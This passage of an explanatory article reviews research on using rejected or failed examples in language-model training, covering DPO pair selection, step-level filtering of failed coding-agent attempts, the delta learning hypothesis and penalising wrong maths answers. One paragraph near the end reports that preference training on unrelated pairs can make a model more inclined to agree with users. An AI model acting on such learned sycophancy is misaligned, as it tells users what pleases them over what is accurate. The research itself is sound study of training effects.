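*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) reports that earlier studies disagree about whether the contrast between answers should be large or small. The advice to use plausible wrong answers can still be compatible with Razin's warning about similar pairs. A wrong solution can be as convincing as a correct one but use different words and a different method, so its internal representation need not be close. A developer could generate plausible wrong answers and then remove the pairs that Razin's score flags. The benchmark scores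 don't show whether displacement occurred in Di's models.

### Keeping the good steps of a failed attempt

A coding agent's attempt may contain dozens of steps, and one bad edit can make it fail. If the whole attempt becomes a rejected example, DPO also lowers the probability of the sensible steps, such as reading the right file. Labelling every step of a failed robot attempt with the lowest reward also penalizes its sensible steps.

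In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) checked 20 failed coding attempts by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. Discarding every failed attempt would have removed 61% of the roughly 25,000 attempts in the collection they used.

Their method keeps the failed attempts but omits the harmful steps from the loss. A language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reads each failed attempt and marks the steps that hinder progress. The student model still sees those steps as context, so it can learn how the agent recovered from them, but it doesn't learn to produce them. Unlike DPO, the method doesn't train the model to make those steps less likely.

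The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

| Attempts used in training | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed, without harmful steps | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| The same 10,000, without harmful steps in the failed attempts | 32.2% |
| The same 10,000, without harmful steps in any attempt | 29.4% |

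The student learned a lot even from failed attempts, because they came from a stronger model that could use the tools. Adding complete failed attempts to the successful ones made the student worse, but adding them with the harmful steps removed made it 1.3 points better than training on successes alone. The interval for this gain is 0.4 to 2.3 points, but retraining the model with a different random seed can change the result by about 1.1 points.

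The language model was a poor judge of individual steps. On 444 steps that people had also labelled, it caught only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it flagged as harmful were harmless. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a June 2026 post from JetBrains Research, warns that too strict a judge wastes useful steps and too lenient a judge leaves mistakes in the training data.

This may explain why removing "harmful" steps from the successful attempts lowered the result by 2.8 points. The judge was instructed to compare each step with an ideal shortest path, so it may have rejected detours that a real agent needs. *SWE-Lego* (2026) uses a narrower rule. It omits steps in expert demonstrations that caused an error message, except when the agent was reproducing a bug or running tests, and this improved performance by more than 2 points. An error message is probably a more reliable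 sign of a mistake than a language model's estimate of the best route.

### Does the chosen or the rejected answer matter more?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the chosen answers matter more than the rejected ones. They collected five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, on different pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Before this training, the model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality. When the rejected answer was always the worst of the five, the score after training rose from 25.8 with a low-quality chosen answer to 36.5 with the best one. Changing the quality of the rejected answer, while keeping the best answer as the chosen one, moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5.

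In a second experiment, improving the chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers stayed about the same. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that preference pairs can improve a model even when the chosen answers come from weaker models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs written entirely by weaker models. Imitating the chosen answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. At a larger scale, they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The resulting model matched Tülu 3, whose developers had used much larger models and GPT-4o's ratings.

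*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar result for a reasoning model. Training the model to imitate answers from Qwen3-32B made it worse, but training it to prefer those answers to ones from Qwen3-0.6B improved its maths and coding.

A formula from Pan and colleagues helps to explain both sets of results. If DPO fully minimised its loss, and the chosen and rejected answers were independent samples from distributions $p_c$ and $p_r$, the trained policy would be

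$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{p_c(y|x)}{p_r(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An answer that is common among the chosen answers but rare among the rejected ones gains most, so the quality of the chosen answers matters. But the policy can also favor a habit far more strongly than the chosen answers do. If a habit appears in 30% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones, the ratio is 1.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises that ratio to the tenth power, which is about 58.

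Geng and colleagues showed that a rejected answer can indicate the direction of improvement without indicating where to stop. Their model normally wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. It wrote 4.4 after training to imitate answers with three headings, but 81 after DPO trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. At that point, it was turning nearly every word into a heading.

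Both groups trained the same Tülu model, so the choice of model can't explain their disagreement, but the range of answers they used probably does. Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the chosen answers widely, and even their narrow gaps between chosen and rejected answers may have been wide enough to give a clear signal. Geng and colleagues found that the gap matters most once the chosen answers are not much worse than the model's own. It makes sense for developers to use excellent answers as the chosen ones when they have them, but a model can still learn from the contrast between a weaker answer and a worse one. The quality of the chosen answers and the size of the gap are hard to separate in practice. According to *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), using a stronger model to write the chosen answers also widens the gap in reasoning quality.

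The contrast has to be about quality, however. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that always using the same two models lets DPO learn their styles instead. If the first model uses a stylistic feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the second in a share $p_r$, that feature alone identifies the chosen answer with accuracy

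$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the chosen answers come from a model that uses bullet points 80% of the time and the rejected answers from one that uses them 30% of the time, picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, identifies the chosen answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't fix this.

When Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on answers from many models, ranked by a language-model judge, its average score rose by 4.80 points. Training it on answers from fixed pairs of models to the same prompts lowered the score by 0.14 points on average. These datasets differ in both the number of answering models and the use of a judge, but adding more answering models without a judge recovered part of the gain for most of the models tested. Di and colleagues' plausible wrong answers may carry a similar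 risk because a different model wrote them.

Fixed pairs can also transmit unwanted behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a policy can become more inclined to agree with users after training on pairs unrelated to agreement, including pairs in which the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B.

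### Training on wrong answers alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a model without chosen answers. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote eight solutions to each of 7,500 maths problems, and in one version of the training they only penalised the wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in at least one attempt.

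| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Reward correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalise wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with a tenth of the weight on correct answers | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

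Penalising wrong answers worked almost as well as GRPO on a single attempt and preserved more variety over many attempts. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that a model trained only on negative examples matched standard reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of problem and beat it on some unfamiliar ones.

Zhu and colleagues explain the result at the level of single words. Penalising a word raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were. This helps if the model already gives good alternatives a reasonable probability, as the untrained Qwen model evidently did, since it solved 97% of the MATH problems when given 256 attempts at each. A model that almost never finds the right answer has few likely good alternatives to raise. The researchers tested mainly Qwen models, which are strong at maths. Performance declined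 when they penalised wrong answers for hundreds of steps, but giving correct answers a small weight prevented this.

These results don't show that DPO would work without good chosen answers. Zhu's policy trained on its own current mistakes, so it was no longer penalized for a mistake once it stopped making it. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of rejected answers and can keep lowering their probability after the policy has stopped giving them, with the side effects that Razin and colleagues describe.

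Some researchers use "training on negatives" to mean imitating wrong solutions, which is nearly the opposite of penalising them. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model improved greatly after imitating 19,000 long solutions with wrong answers, though it stayed 5–10% below a model that had imitated correct ones. The wrong solutions came from the much stronger model DeepSeek-R1 and contained useful habits, such as checking earlier steps, just as the failed coding attempts showed how to use the tools. Imitation helps less when a model has already learned such habits. When Di and colleagues had their three models imitate wrong solutions after reinforcement learning, all three average scores fell, by 0.3 to 1.8 points.
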